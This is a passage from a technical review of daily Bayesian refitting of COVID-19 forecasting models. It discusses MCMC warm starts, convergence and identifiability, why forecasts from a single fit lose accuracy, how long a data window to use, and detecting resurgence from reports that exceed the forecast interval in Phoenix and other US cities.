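Their estimates of the distancing setpoint $p_0$, from data up to 26 June, show how lopsided the posteriors could be. The best estimate for Los Angeles was 0.45, at the top of its 95% credible interval of 0.38 to 0.45. In a Gaussian posterior, it would be in the middle. Atlanta's best estimate, 0.54, fell outside its interval of 0.41 to 0.52. This can happen when the best-fitting combination of parameters lies in a region of the posterior that contains little of the probability.

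New York probably had a different problem. The model requires distancing to start after transmission does, and the best estimate for both was 23 February, so the posterior probably stops abruptly at that limit. A Gaussian centred there would put about half its probability on dates the model rules out.

Errors would also accumulate if each day's prior were a formula approximating the previous day's posterior. A poor approximation on Monday would distort Tuesday's posterior, and Tuesday's approximation would add its own error. After a month, the forecast would depend on 30 successive approximations. A daily refit uses all the reports again, so a bad run doesn't affect later ones.

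Refitting also makes it easier to change the model. When Lin and colleagues added a second distancing period for Phoenix, using data up to 18 June, they estimated that the period had started on 24 May. The old posterior contained no information about the three new parameters, so the fit had to use the reports from late May and early June again.

### What a warm start saves

A warm start passes the best estimate, the covariance and the step size to the next run, but not the posterior itself. Lin and colleagues reported that this greatly reduced the mixing time, the number of steps before the starting point stops affecting the results. Their later runs are 200,000 iterations shorter than the first, with 50,000 saved by shorter preparation and 150,000 by keeping fewer samples. Keeping fewer samples is reasonable if the inherited proposal is better tuned, because successive samples then resemble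 each other less.

A warm start, which begins the chain at yesterday's best estimate, does not change the distribution being sampled, because the acceptance rule contains only the prior and the likelihood of all the reports. A chain run on the same reports from a random guess would converge on the same posterior. Using yesterday's posterior as the prior in a full refit would count the older reports twice, but a warm start does not.

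The chains have to run long enough, which is a concern if the posterior has two separate peaks. *PyBioNetFit and the Biological Property Specification Language* reports that a chain may only rarely cross from one peak to another. If new reports create a better-fitting peak far from the old one, a chain that starts every morning at yesterday's peak might never reach it, and nothing in its output would look wrong.

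Starting several chains at random points is one way to check for this. *Using PyBioNetFit to Leverage Qualitative and Quantitative Data in Biological Model Parameterization* (2025), which fitted a model of signalling inside cells, started every chain at a random point within the prior. Each chain ran for 25,000 iterations of burn-in, 25,000 of tuning and 250,000 of sampling. Lin and colleagues would have needed to draw starting points from a range narrower than their prior, which allowed values of $\beta$ up to a million per day and would have made nearly every random start unrealistic.

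PyBioNetFit also offers parallel tempering, which runs several chains at once. Some chains sample a flattened version of the posterior, where they can move easily between peaks, and the chains swap positions from time to time. This takes more computing, so a daily system might keep the warm start and use tempering or random starts as an occasional check.

### Drawing the forecast

Once the chain has finished, the forecast itself takes little work. The distribution of the number of reports $y$ on some future day is

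$$p(y \mid \text{data}) = \int \text{NB}\!\left(y;\ r,\ \frac{r}{r + I(\theta)}\right) p(\theta \mid \text{data})\, d\theta$$

where NB is the negative binomial distribution and $I(\theta)$ is the model's expected count for that day. The integral averages the reporting noise over all plausible parameter values. The computer approximates it by simulating many counts, each with a parameter set picked at random from the chain.

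Suppose one parameter set has $r = 12$ and predicts 500 reports, and another has $r = 9$ and predicts 560. The random draws might be 431 and 702, and both go into the simulated counts. Each draw uses its own value of $r$ because the chain estimates $r$ together with the other parameters. Parameter sets that fit the past less well tend to have a lower $r$, which makes their draws noisier.

The limits of the 95% credible interval are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these counts, and estimating percentiles this far out takes many draws. With 1,000 simulated counts, only 25 lie above the upper limit, so the limit would shift noticeably if the simulation were run again. With 10,000 counts, 250 lie above it, which makes the limit more stable. The extra draws take little computation compared with the 400,000 solutions that the chain needed, and they are worthwhile because Lin and colleagues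 used the upper limit to detect new increases in transmission.

The same procedure also gives intervals for days that have already passed. These intervals show whether the model can reproduce past reports, but they do not test its forecasts, because the model was fitted to those same reports.

### Checking the chain

MCMC produces a sample whether or not the chain has run long enough, so modelers have to check that it has. When Mallela and colleagues applied the method to the 50 states, they looked at trace plots, which show the value of each parameter and of the log-likelihood at every iteration. A healthy trace looks like a level, fuzzy band, while a trend means that the chain is still moving towards the region of good fits. The team also looked at plots of each pair of parameters and compared the model's predictions with the data.

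Inspecting trace plots can't reveal a second posterior peak that the chain never visited. It also takes time, because seven parameters and a log-likelihood for each of 15 areas make 120 plots a day. Comparing several chains from different starting points is a stronger test and easier to automate. If the chains differ from each other by more than each one varies internally, at least one has not converged.

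Neighbouring samples are also similar, so the kept samples contain less information than their number suggests. For a Gaussian posterior, a well-tuned random walk takes about three iterations per parameter to produce the equivalent of one independent sample. With seven parameters, that is 21 iterations, so 300,000 iterations give the equivalent of about 14,000 independent samples, which is plenty for a 95% interval. A lopsided posterior gives fewer, and if the posterior has two peaks, a chain stuck at one of them can give a precise but wrong answer.

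### What a single peak shows

Lin and colleagues claimed identifiability because the marginal posteriors (each parameter's distribution averaged over all the others) had single peaks. They argued that this helps forecasting because the simulated epidemic curves cluster around one central path. With two distinct peaks, half the curves might rise while the other half fell.

A posterior with a single peak can still be very wide. When Lin and colleagues fitted the version with two distancing periods to Boston, the 95% credible interval for the second setpoint ran from 0.06 to 0.97, out of a possible range of 0 to 1. Even if that distribution has one peak, the data barely constrain the parameter.

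Two parameters can also have single-peaked marginals when the data determine only some combination of them, as with $p_0$ and $m_b$. Marginals can obscure peaks too, because they average over the other parameters. If the joint posterior of two parameters consists of two parallel diagonal ridges, each marginal may show one broad hump. Pairwise plots, which Lin and colleagues published for New York, would reveal such ridges. But seven parameters have 21 pairs, and some structures involve three or more parameters.

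Profile likelihood is a more direct test. It fixes one parameter at a series of values and refits all the others each time. If the fit barely gets worse, the other parameters can compensate and the data do not determine the fixed one. The 2025 cell-signalling study used this test. It estimated only two of its model's rate constants, both of which had passed, along with three scaling factors and a noise parameter.

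Another kind of evidence is whether estimates hold steady as data come in. Mallela and colleagues estimated $\beta$ for every state three times, with data up to 21 May, 21 June and 21 July 2020. The largest difference between a state's June estimate and the average of its three estimates was 12%, in Kansas. But they had fixed the start of distancing in advance, which removes the trade-off that probably inflated New York's $\beta$. Estimates can also be stable but wrong if every fit uses the same incorrect fixed value.

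### Later uses and the rising cost

The 2019 version of PyBioNetFit had Metropolis–Hastings sampling but no adaptive version. Release 1.1.9 added the adaptive method from the daily forecasting system. Mallela and colleagues ran the original Python code and the new release and got consistent results. This is good evidence against programming errors, but both programs use the same algorithm and would share its weaknesses.

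Miller, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of early nonpharmaceutical interventions aimed at slowing transmission of Coronavirus Disease*, used PyBioNetFit to fit the same model to the Navajo Nation and four surrounding states, with data up to 14 September 2020. They also fixed the start of distancing instead of estimating it, and drew the distribution of reports by resampling the posterior. Both studies analyzed a completed period, so neither needed a new fit every day.

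Daily refitting takes more computation as an epidemic goes on, and Lin and colleagues warned that this might make daily runs impractical in some circumstances. For New York, the model covered about 120 days on 21 June and would have covered 313 by the end of the year. If solving time grows in proportion to the number of days covered, each run would by then take about 2.6 times as long.

The model also tends to gain parameters over time. Adding a second distancing period raises the number from seven to ten. By the same rule of thumb for Gaussian posteriors, the chain would then need about 40% more iterations to produce as many independent samples.

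Each daily refit simulates the epidemic from its first day, so over a long epidemic most of the computation repeats earlier days. After 300 refits, the computer has simulated 45,150 days for every MCMC iteration in the daily schedule. A recursive method that processes each report once would simulate 300 days.

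## Why a forecast from a single fit loses accuracy

Daily refitting is worth the growing amount of computation only if old fits go out of date. Lin and colleagues illustrated that they do by forecasting the New York and Phoenix epidemics from five successive dates each, from 20 March to 19 May 2020 for New York and from 9 April to 18 June for Phoenix. The forecasts were accurate for a limited time, and the team concluded that staying accurate requires continual re-estimation. The plots show old forecasts becoming inaccurate but don't separate the possible reasons. A forecast may start from the wrong level of cases or use the wrong growth rate, or transmission may change after the fit. How much refitting helps depends on which of these has happened.

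### Three sources of error

While cases grow or shrink exponentially, the three errors simply add up on a logarithmic scale. The forecast of log cases $h$ days ahead is too high by

$$E(h) = a + b\,h + \Delta \cdot \max(0,\ h - c)$$

Here $a$ is the error in the starting level, $b$ is the error in the estimated growth rate, and $\Delta$ is a real fall in the growth rate that begins $c$ days after the forecast origin. The forecast number of cases is too high by a factor of $e^{E(h)}$.

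| Error | 1 day ahead | 7 days ahead | 14 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level 10% too high | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Growth rate too high by 0.01 a day | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.15 |
| Growth rate falls by 0.10 after day 3 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 3.00 |

An out-of-date state starts the forecast at the wrong level. This error matters most for tomorrow's forecast and stays the same in percentage terms at longer horizons. An error in the growth rate compounds, so it is hard to notice after a day but substantial after two weeks.

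A change in transmission does not affect a forecast's accuracy until it shows up in reported cases. It can then cause far more error than a typical mistake in estimating the growth rate, because behaviour can change that rate by much more. In Germany, for example, rapid growth gave way to a slow decline during March 2020. Because reports lag behind infections, the change that ruins a forecast may have happened before the forecast was made.

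### What new data do when nothing has changed

Suppose that transmission stays constant and the model is correct. Let $q$ be any quantity the forecaster wants to know, such as log cases on day 41. The law of total variance relates its uncertainty before and after new reports:

$$\text{Var}(q \mid \text{old}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(q \mid \text{old, new})\big] + \text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[q \mid \text{old, new}]\big)$$

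The last term cannot be negative, so refitting does not increase the variance on average, although a surprising report can widen the posterior on a given day. The central forecast moves with each report, but the forecaster cannot predict in which direction, so there is no systematic error for the refit to correct.

For example, suppose log cases grow by 0.10 a day, with daily noise that has a standard deviation of 0.2, roughly 20% of the count. A straight line fitted to the first 20 days predicts the trend on day 41 to within a factor of 1.6 either way, using a 95% range. A line fitted to 27 days predicts it to within a factor of 1.3. The count reported on day 41 is also noisy, so its 95% range narrows less, from a factor of 1.8 to 1.6.

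Temfack and Wyse saw the same pattern in simulated epidemics with constant incubation and recovery rates. The credible intervals for both rates narrowed steadily as daily counts arrived, and the estimates were close to the true values.

### A worked example: growth that stops

Now suppose that log cases grow by 0.10 a day for 20 days and then stay flat, with the same noise. If log cases start at zero on day 0, the true trend is 2.0 from day 20 onwards. The latest report is from day 27, and the forecaster wants to predict the trend one day and 14 days later, on days 28 and 41.

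On average, a single fit on day 20 estimates growth of 0.10 and predicts log cases of 2.8 on day 28 and 4.1 on day 41. These predictions are too high by 0.8 and 2.1, so the forecast number of cases is too high by factors of $e^{0.8} = 2.2$ and $e^{2.1} = 8.2$.

**Refit on all 27 days, still assuming constant growth.** With normal noise and flat priors, the Bayesian central estimate is the ordinary least-squares line. Its slope is

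$$\hat g = \frac{\sum (t-14)\,y_t}{\sum (t-14)^2}$$

where $y_t$ is log cases on day $t$ and 14 is the middle day. The denominator is 1,638. Had growth continued, the numerator would average 163.8. But the last seven days fall below the old line by 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.7, which lowers the numerator by

$$0.1 \times 7 + 0.2 \times 8 + \dots + 0.7 \times 13 = 30.8$$

The estimated growth rate is therefore $133.0 / 1{,}638 = 0.081$, even though the count has not grown for a full week. The fitted line passes through the average log count, 1.296, on day 14. Extending it gives log counts of $1.296 + 14 \times 0.0812 = 2.43$ on day 28 and $1.296 + 27 \times 0.0812 = 3.49$ on day 41, which overestimate the counts themselves by factors of 1.5 and 4.4.

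If the forecaster keeps the old growth rate but restarts from the exact level on day 27, the predictions are 2.1 and 3.4, which are too high by factors of 1.1 and 4.1.

**Refit on the last seven days only.** These days are all flat, so the estimated growth rate is zero on average and the forecast has no bias. But seven noisy points do not determine a slope well. The standard error of the predicted trend on day $t$ is

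$$0.2\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{7} + \frac{(t-24)^2}{28}}$$

which is 0.17 for day 28 and 0.65 for day 41. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 95% ranges of a factor of 1.4 and 3.6 either way.

| Forecast | Day 28 | Day 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit once on day 20 | 2.2 times too high | 8.2 times too high |
| Refit on all 27 days | 1.5 times too high | 4.4 times too high |
| Old growth from the day-27 level | 1.1 times too high | 4.1 times too high |
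| Refit on the last 7 days | Right on average, within a factor of 1.4 | Right on average, within a factor of 3.6 |

The full refit roughly halves the error of the old forecast for day 41, but its forecast is still 4.4 times too high, which makes it useless for planning hospital beds. The refit also does slightly worse than keeping the old growth rate and correcting the level. Because a single line is fitted to both the growing and the flat days, it is 42% above the true level on day 27.

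Waiting for more data improves the estimate only slowly. By day 40, when the series has as many flat days as growing ones, the constant-growth model still estimates growth of 0.048 a day.

The refit's uncertainty range doesn't reveal the problem either. If the model also estimates the noise, it fits part of the bend as extra scatter, which raises the estimated standard deviation from 0.20 to about 0.25. The 95% range for the trend on day 41 then extends a factor of 1.4 above and below the estimate, so the true value is far outside it.

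The 27 days of reports include the change in growth, but the full refit cannot capture it because the model has a single growth rate. A model with one growth rate up to day 20 and another afterwards, fitted to all 27 days, is right on average, with 95% ranges of a factor of 1.3 for day 28 and 2.3 for day 41. It does better than the seven-day fit because the first 20 days help to determine the level from which the second line starts. However, it has an unfair advantage because it is given the date of the change in advance. A forecaster would have to estimate that date too, as Lin and colleagues did when they added a second distancing period for Phoenix.

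The Phoenix forecasts also show that daily refitting isn't enough when the model lacks the right parameters. Every day, the team refitted the version of the model with one distancing period, but in June 2020 reported cases repeatedly exceeded the upper limits of its forecasts. The version with two periods fitted the same data much better.

### How long a window to use

If the model cannot represent a change, the forecaster can drop the data from before it. The cost is a noisier estimate. For a window of $w$ days and noise with standard deviation $s$, the variance of the estimated growth rate is

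$$\text{Var}(\hat g) = \frac{12\,s^2}{w\,(w^2 - 1)}$$

Halving the window therefore makes the variance about eight times as large. A longer window reduces this variance but may introduce bias by including days when transmission was different. Continuing the example, these are the errors in the forecast for day 41 from windows that all end on day 27:

| Window | Average overshoot | 95% range around that average | Typical total error |
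|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | None | Factor of 3.6 | Factor of 1.9 |
| 10 days | Factor of 1.3 | Factor of 2.2 | Factor of 1.6 |
| 14 days | Factor of 2.1 | Factor of 1.7 | Factor of 2.3 |
| 27 days | Factor of 4.4 | Factor of 1.3 | Factor of 4.5 |

The last column combines bias and noise as a root-mean-square error on the log scale. The 10-day window has the lowest error, although it reaches back into the growth period. It also has the lowest error for day 28, by a small margin. A little bias is worth accepting here for a steadier slope.

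A forecaster can't choose the best window from such a table, because which window is best depends on when transmission changed. If growth had continued throughout, the 27-day window would typically have been off by a factor of 1.15, and the seven-day window by a factor of 1.9. Short windows therefore make forecasts worse during weeks when transmission isn't changing.

Longer windows also work better when reports are noisier. At New York's noise level of about 29%, the seven-day window's 95% ranges widen to a factor of 1.6 for day 28 and 6.2 for day 41. A two-week forecast could therefore be six times too high or too low, which makes it of little use.

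Forecasters who let the transmission rate vary still have to choose how many days of recent data to use. Gaglione, Braca and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Bayesian Learning and Forecasting of Epidemic Evolution*, argue that fixed parameters are inappropriate when governments suddenly impose and relax restrictions. Their method estimates the transmission rate anew each day, fits a straight line to the estimates from the last $L$ days, and assumes that the trend will continue. The forecaster sets a minimum and a maximum for $L$. By their formula, going from $L = 7$ to $L = 14$ cuts the variance of the slope by a factor of 6.7 if the estimates scatter equally, but the forecast then responds more slowly to the end of a lockdown.

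### Why a deterministic model cannot correct its level alone

In the worked example, applying the old growth rate to the current level gave a very good forecast for the next day. Lin and colleagues could not do this because the parameters alone determine today's state in their deterministic model. The model has no separate quantity for how far today's infections exceed yesterday's prediction.

Raising the detection rate $f_D$ increases expected reports by the same percentage on every day since January, so it can't fill this gap without also raising the spring peak. The other parameters have the same limitation to varying degrees. Any new value has to fit the whole history as well as the latest reports.

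One of the team's simulations shows where this could cause problems. To test whether a single mass gathering could have started a new upward trend, they moved 50,000 people in New York and 5,000 in Phoenix from the susceptible group to the first incubation stage on 30 May 2020. Daily cases rose abruptly, but the slope of the curve hardly changed, so they concluded that a one-time event could not explain the rise in Phoenix.

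If such a gathering had really happened, the correct adjustment would have been to raise the number of infected people without changing the parameters. The researchers could do that by hand in a simulation, but the daily fit has no parameter for it, so it would have to account for the extra cases another way, such as with a lower distancing setpoint $p_0$. The lower setpoint would imply faster growth from then on, and the forecast would probably be too high until later reports corrected it.

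This rigidity also has a benefit. A single high Monday count barely changes a model that has to fit five months of data, but a model that adjusts its level every day can end up following noise. Temfack and Wyse adjust the level by running many simulated epidemics and shifting each one towards the new report, by less when reports are noisier. Their method can therefore follow a jump in infections without treating it as a lasting change in transmission.

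### Why early data say little about the peak

A two-week forecast depends mostly on the current growth rate. Predicting when an epidemic will peak also requires knowing what will end its growth.

In the SIR model, the peak depends on $\mathcal{R}_0$, the ratio of the transmission rate to the recovery rate, but early reports mainly show the difference between the two rates. Clum and Mixon (2020), in *Parameter estimation in the SIR model from early infections*, argue that the difference does not determine the ratio and that noise would hide any further information about the ratio in the early data.

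In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) simulated an epidemic among 10 million people with a transmission rate of 0.21 and a recovery rate of 0.07, which give an $\mathcal{R}_0$ of 3. These values were meant to resemble New York before its lockdown. They added noise to the daily infections, estimated both rates by maximum likelihood, and repeated this 1,000 times. The estimates lay along a line on which the two rates rise and fall together, and the estimated $\mathcal{R}_0$ ranged from 1.88 to 5.01.

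Two outbreaks at the ends of that range can have the same early growth rate. Under the SIR equations, the milder one would peak with 13% of the population infectious at once and the other with 48%, a difference that matters for hospital planning.

The noise in this simulation was heavy, with a standard deviation of about 32,000 cases a day, roughly twice the expected count on day 80. Cleaner data would narrow the range. But the team's mathematical analysis shows that the problem doesn't come from the noise alone. Until about 80% of the time to the peak has passed, adding the same amount to both rates changes the curve less than any other change of equal size. Early on, daily infections are approximately

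$$\beta\, I(0)\, e^{(\beta-\gamma)t}$$

so adding the same amount to $\beta$ and $\gamma$ leaves the growth rate alone and only rescales the curve. If the share of cases that testing detects is also unknown, as in New York, a different detection rate can hide the rescaling entirely.

Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, tracked how this knowledge builds up day by day. They simulated SIR outbreaks with little noise and compared how probable the true value of each quantity was before and after seeing the data. After five days, the true growth rate was more than 25 times as probable as under the prior. The true date and height of the peak also quickly became more probable, and were more than 20 times as probable as under the prior by the time of the peak. $\mathcal{R}_0$ and the final size of the outbreak remained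 poorly determined, and the transmission rate was the hardest to estimate. Slow or mild outbreaks were less informative, even though they provided more days of data before the peak.

These conditions are favourable because the simulated epidemic follows the fitted model exactly and the parameters never change. Even so, much of the information about the peak arrives when the peak is close.

In 2020, most first waves ended because people changed their behaviour, long before susceptible people ran low. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied this kind of peak with an SIR model in which susceptible people enter confinement at a rate $q$ and leave it at a rate $p$. In the long run, a share $p/(p+q)$ of susceptible people is outside confinement. If that share is small enough, cases peak and decline. Otherwise, growth slows for a while and then continues at a lower rate.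 Growth slows in both cases, so a slowdown alone doesn't show that a peak is coming.

Their median estimates for Spain show how small a change in parameters separates growth from decline. With a transmission rate of 0.425 and a removal rate of 0.021 per day, cases eventually decline only if less than 4.9% of susceptible people remain outside confinement. The estimates of $p = 0.007$ and $q = 0.062$ put the share at 10%, so cases would keep growing by about 2% a day. Values of 0.003 and 0.066 would put it at 4.3%, and cases would slowly fall. On 29 March, 18 days after schools closed, the growth rates in these two scenarios would have been 0.13 and 0.11 a day, and the number of active cases would have differed by about a fifth, which a slightly different transmission rate could easily explain.

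When Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, they estimated a 26% chance that the confinement then in place would produce a peak. Cases peaked around 18 April, but the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, so the peak doesn't make the forecast wrong. The forecast applied to conditions that ended one day after its last data point, and no analysis of the earlier reports could have revealed the new rules.

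The forecast was uncertain even without noise in the data. The team also generated a noise-free series from the model, using parameter values for which cases never stop growing, and fitted the model to the growth phase. The possible trajectories still spread widely, and the fit gave a 3% chance that the epidemic was under control. Adding data sometimes widened the forecast range, in both the real and the artificial series. This is compatible with the law of total variance, which guarantees narrowing only on average over the data that might arrive.

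Castro and colleagues conclude that no one can forecast a turning point precisely. Their Spanish results support this for peaks that depend on behaviour, though the results come from one country and one simple model. Case and colleagues' simulations suggest that peaks caused by running out of susceptible people may be easier to forecast, provided the outbreak is fast and the reports are good.

The later course of the Spanish epidemic also remained uncertain after the peak. Castro and colleagues refitted their model with data up to 9 May, three weeks after the peak, and estimated when the number of active cases would fall below 1,000. The range of likely dates spanned about three months, centred on the end of October.

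## Detecting a change in transmission when reports leave the forecast interval

When transmission changes, forecasts made before the change go wrong, and their errors are early evidence of the change. Lin and colleagues used daily forecasts mainly for this, with the stated aim of detecting new trends as early as possible.

### The two-day rule

Every daily fit produces a predictive distribution for the next day's report, so each new report tests the model. If the model is right, a report exceeds the 97.5th percentile, the upper limit of the 95% credible interval, with probability 0.025. Lin and colleagues call such a report an upward-trending rare event. Because one occurs about every 40 days even when the model is right, a single high report is weak evidence that transmission has changed.

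An anomaly is two consecutive daily reports above the upper limit of the forecast interval. Each has a probability of 0.025, so if the days are independent, the probability of both is $0.025^2 = 0.000625$, or about once in 1,600 days. The team took an anomaly as a sign that transmission had increased beyond what the model could explain. Because they refitted the model every day, the second report had to exceed a limit that already took the first into account.

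Noisy reporting raises the interval's upper limit far above the forecast. At New York's noise level, $r = 12$, a forecast of 1,000 reports has an upper limit of 1,645. The table gives the chance of an alarm when the true average has risen above the forecast, assuming the forecast stays at 1,000.

| True average | One report exceeds the limit | Two in a row do | Days to reach this average at 5% daily growth |
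|---|---|---|---|
| Same as forecast | 2.5% | 0.06% | – |
| 20% higher | 11% | 1.1% | 4 |
| 50% higher | 34% | 11% | 8 |
| Twice as high | 71% | 51% | 14 |

If reports begin to grow by 5% a day while the forecast stays flat, the chance that an anomaly has occurred first exceeds one half on the 12th day. With Poisson noise, the upper limit of the forecast interval would be about 1,060 reports, and an anomaly would probably occur by the third day.

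### Nine anomalies in Phoenix

In the Phoenix area, nine anomalies occurred in data up to 18 June 2020, before rapid and sustained growth in reported cases. The team estimated that the second distancing period began on 24 May (95% credible interval, 20 to 28 May). Eight of the nine anomalies came after that, starting on 2 June.

The delay was therefore nine days, or between five and 13 days given the credible interval. Part of it is the incubation period, which averages 5.3 days in the model, so infections from 24 May would start to show up in expected reports around 29 May. The extra cases took about four more days to push two reports in a row over the limit.

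Nine days probably underestimates the real delay. The model has no reporting delay, so its date for the change is probably late by about the actual time from infection to report. If that time in Arizona matched the German median of 11.4 days, the real change happened around 18 May and the alarm came 15 days later. According to *Identify successful restrictions in suppressing the early outbreak of COVID-19 in Arizona*, the state's stay-at-home order ended on 16 May. The dates fit well, but this is weak evidence because the German delay may not apply to Arizona.

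The nine-day figure also depends on hindsight, because the estimate of 24 May used another two weeks of reports. On 2 June a forecaster would have had an alarm but would not have known when transmission changed.

One of the nine anomalies came before the inferred change. A single area should produce only about 0.05 false alarms in 80 days, so either this anomaly occurred by chance or the reports were less independent than the rule assumes.

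Lin and colleagues suggested that anomalies may be especially informative when the forecast intervals are also widening, as they were in Phoenix. But a wider interval has a higher upper limit, so later high reports are less likely to count as rare events.

### Alarms in other cities

Lin and colleagues published alarm records for ten of the 15 areas.

| Area | Inferred start of second distancing period | Anomalies |
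|---|---|---|
| Miami | 19 April | Yes |
| Phoenix | 24 May | Nine |
| Houston | 27 May | Yes |
| Seattle | 7 June | Yes |
| San Francisco | 12 June | Yes |
| Chicago | One period preferred | Two |
| New York, Los Angeles, Dallas, Washington | One period preferred | None |

Anomalies occurred in all five areas with a second distancing period and in one of the other five. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a run of unexpectedly high reports both sets off the alarm and makes a model with a second period fit better. It suggests that the alarms picked up lasting trends, but it can't show that people had relaxed their distancing.

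Chicago's two anomalies look like a false alarm, but the evidence is ambiguous. The team chose between one and two periods using the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, scores that reward a good fit and penalise extra parameters. They accepted a second period only if both scores favoured it by more than 10 points. Chicago's scores favoured it by 18 and 9.5 points, so the Bayesian score fell just short. The anomalies came near the end of the study period and may have been early signs of a real change. However, Dallas had almost the same margins, 18 and 9.4, and no anomalies.

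### Could one large gathering set off the alarm?

The team's simulated gatherings barely changed the slope of the epidemic curve, so they ruled out a single event as the cause of the growth in Phoenix. Such an event could still set off the alarm. With New York's detection rate, the 50,000 infections simulated there produce about $50{,}000 \times 0.56 \times 0.12 \approx 3{,}400$ extra reports, about 620 of them on the peak day. If the forecast is 1,000, the expected count that day is about 1,620. A report then has a better than 40% chance of exceeding the limit of 1,645, and the days on either side are nearly as high. Two rare events in a row would be quite likely, even though nobody had changed their behaviour.

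One report outside the forecast interval isn't enough to tell whether a one-time burst or a lasting change in transmission caused it. Later reports can help. After a burst, the percentage gap between the reports and the old forecast stays roughly constant, whereas after a lasting change it keeps growing.

The simulation is also limited evidence about Phoenix. In this model, the transmission rate and the level of distancing control the slope, so adding infected people on a single day was bound to leave the slope almost unchanged. Repeated gatherings over several weeks would look much the same as relaxed distancing, and case counts alone could not distinguish the two.

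### How many false alarms to expect

The team's published animations of daily forecasts each cover 80 days. Over 15 areas, this comes to about 1,200 checks, and the expected number of false alarms is

$$1{,}200 \times 0.000625 = 0.75$$

Raising an alarm after two consecutive reports outside the forecast interval gives a roughly even chance of at least one false alarm somewhere. Acting on every report outside the interval would produce about 30 false alarms. Waiting for three in a row would reduce the expected number to about 0.02 but delay every true alarm by at least a day.

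The calculation assumes that days are independent, but in real reports weekday cycles make rare events bunch together on the days when laboratories report most. The effect on this rule is fairly small. If all 30 rare events fell on the same two neighbouring weekdays, the expected number of false alarms would rise only from 0.75 to about 1.3.

Batch reporting is a bigger problem than chance, because a laboratory that clears a backlog over two days can produce high reports on both days. If one in five high reports were followed by another, the expected number of pairs would be $30 \times 0.2 = 6$. The rule's false alarm rate therefore depends mostly on how often high reports come in pairs, which a forecaster would have to measure from past data.

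The rule can also miss real changes, partly because of daily refitting. Each high report enters the next fit and raises the forecast, so if growth increases gradually, the forecast may rise fast enough that no two consecutive reports exceed the limit. A model that adapts quickly therefore gives better forecasts during a gradual change but makes the rule less sensitive to it.

### Testing recent reports against an older fit

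One solution is to leave the most recent days out of the fit, so that a new trend in those days can't shift the forecast and mask the change. Jombart, Ghozzi and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time monitoring of COVID-19 dynamics using automated trend fitting and anomaly detection*, did this with calls about possible COVID-19 to health service telephone lines in England. For each local area, they fitted several simple trend models to 35 days of data, chose the best, and extended it over the following seven days. They then counted how many of those seven days lay above the 95% prediction interval.

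In Leicester, the method would have flagged one day in the seven-day window on 7 June 2020, two on 10 June and three on 11 June. The government imposed a local lockdown on 29 June. The calls arrived with little delay because callers did not have to wait for a test result, but some callers had other illnesses. The team also knew that restrictions had followed when it highlighted Leicester and one other outbreak, so the example provides little evidence of how often the method raises false alarms.

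In simulations, the method typically needed three to five days after a change in transmission to reach a 50% chance of detecting it. The conditions were favourable, because the simulated reports had no delay and the team tuned the alarm threshold to the same simulations.

In *Detecting Outbreaks Using a Latent Field*, Safta, Ray and Bridgman (2024) also tested reports against an older fit. They fitted a model to data from three neighbouring New Mexico counties up to 15 September 2020, about when the autumn wave began, and compared the next two weeks of reports with a single forecast. Safta and Ray, who had worked on the daily forecasts with Lin, now used a stricter rule that required three consecutive reports above the forecast's 99th percentile. If reports were independent, the probability of this happening by chance would be one in a million.

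The alarm went off in all three counties. When the team repeated the test from 15 August, many reports exceeded the limit, but never three in a row. A conventional detector missed the autumn wave in two counties and raised false alarms for August in two. Such a detector normally relies on years of earlier data, which don't exist for a new disease.

The result was fragile, however. Bridgman, Safta and Ray (2024), in the second part of *Detecting Outbreaks Using a Latent Field*, replaced MCMC with a faster approximation of the posterior that could handle all 33 counties in the state. In the same three counties, this method again found the autumn wave within a week, but it also raised false alarms in August in Santa Fe and Valencia, which had only about 12 cases a day at their summer peaks. Averaging over two weeks removed the false alarms but slowed detection.

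### Why a resurgence is hard to see early

Low counts are typical of the period before a new wave. In *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time* (2022), Parag and Donnelly examined how fast any method could detect a resurgence, meaning a rise of the reproduction number $R$ from below 1 to above it. They assumed perfect reporting, with every case counted on time. If a forecaster estimates $R$ from a window of recent days, the standard error is at least about

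$$\sqrt{\frac{R}{\Lambda}}$$

where $\Lambda$ is roughly the number of recent cases, weighted by how infectious they are now. With 10 cases a day for a week, $\Lambda$ is about 70, and an $R$ of 1.3 has a standard error of 0.14. The rise above 1 is then only about two standard errors. With 1,000 cases a day the standard error is 0.014, and the rise is obvious.

Parag and Donnelly simulated 1,000 epidemics for each of five diseases and compared real-time estimates with estimates that also used later data. Detecting a resurgence took at least five to ten times as long as detecting that an epidemic had come under control, because control measures usually begin when cases are high. The delay for a resurgence was of the order of one generation time, the average time between a person's infection and the infections they cause. Reporting delays add to this.

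Large case counts help less when reports are as noisy as New York's, where a day with 1,000 expected reports is as uncertain in percentage terms as a perfectly counted day with 12 cases. A big metropolitan area with erratic reporting can therefore face much the same difficulty as a small county.

Adding up reports from different places can hide a resurgence too. If 900 of an area's 1,000 daily cases are falling by 2% a day and the other 100 are growing by 10%, the total after a week is about 976, which looks like a slow decline although the growing cluster has almost doubled. After two weeks the total is still only about 1,060. *Risk averse reproduction numbers improve resurgence detection* proposes an alternative statistic, $E$, that gives more weight to groups where cases are growing, and tests it on six COVID-19 datasets. *The R = 1 threshold can misclassify epidemic stability* notes that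 an average $R$ of 1 can also conceal early signs of a resurgence. This can happen even within a single metropolitan area, and Lin and colleagues' Atlanta series combined 29 counties.

Parag and Donnelly conclude that better data would help more than better models of case counts, and that acting early may be worth some false alarms. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025) tested the idea about better data in *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection*, which covers COVID-19 in the United States from January 2021 to June 2022. They estimated recent growth from 12 daily data sources, including case counts, doctor visits, internet searches and surveys, and tried to detect 488 upward trends in 152 hospital regions.

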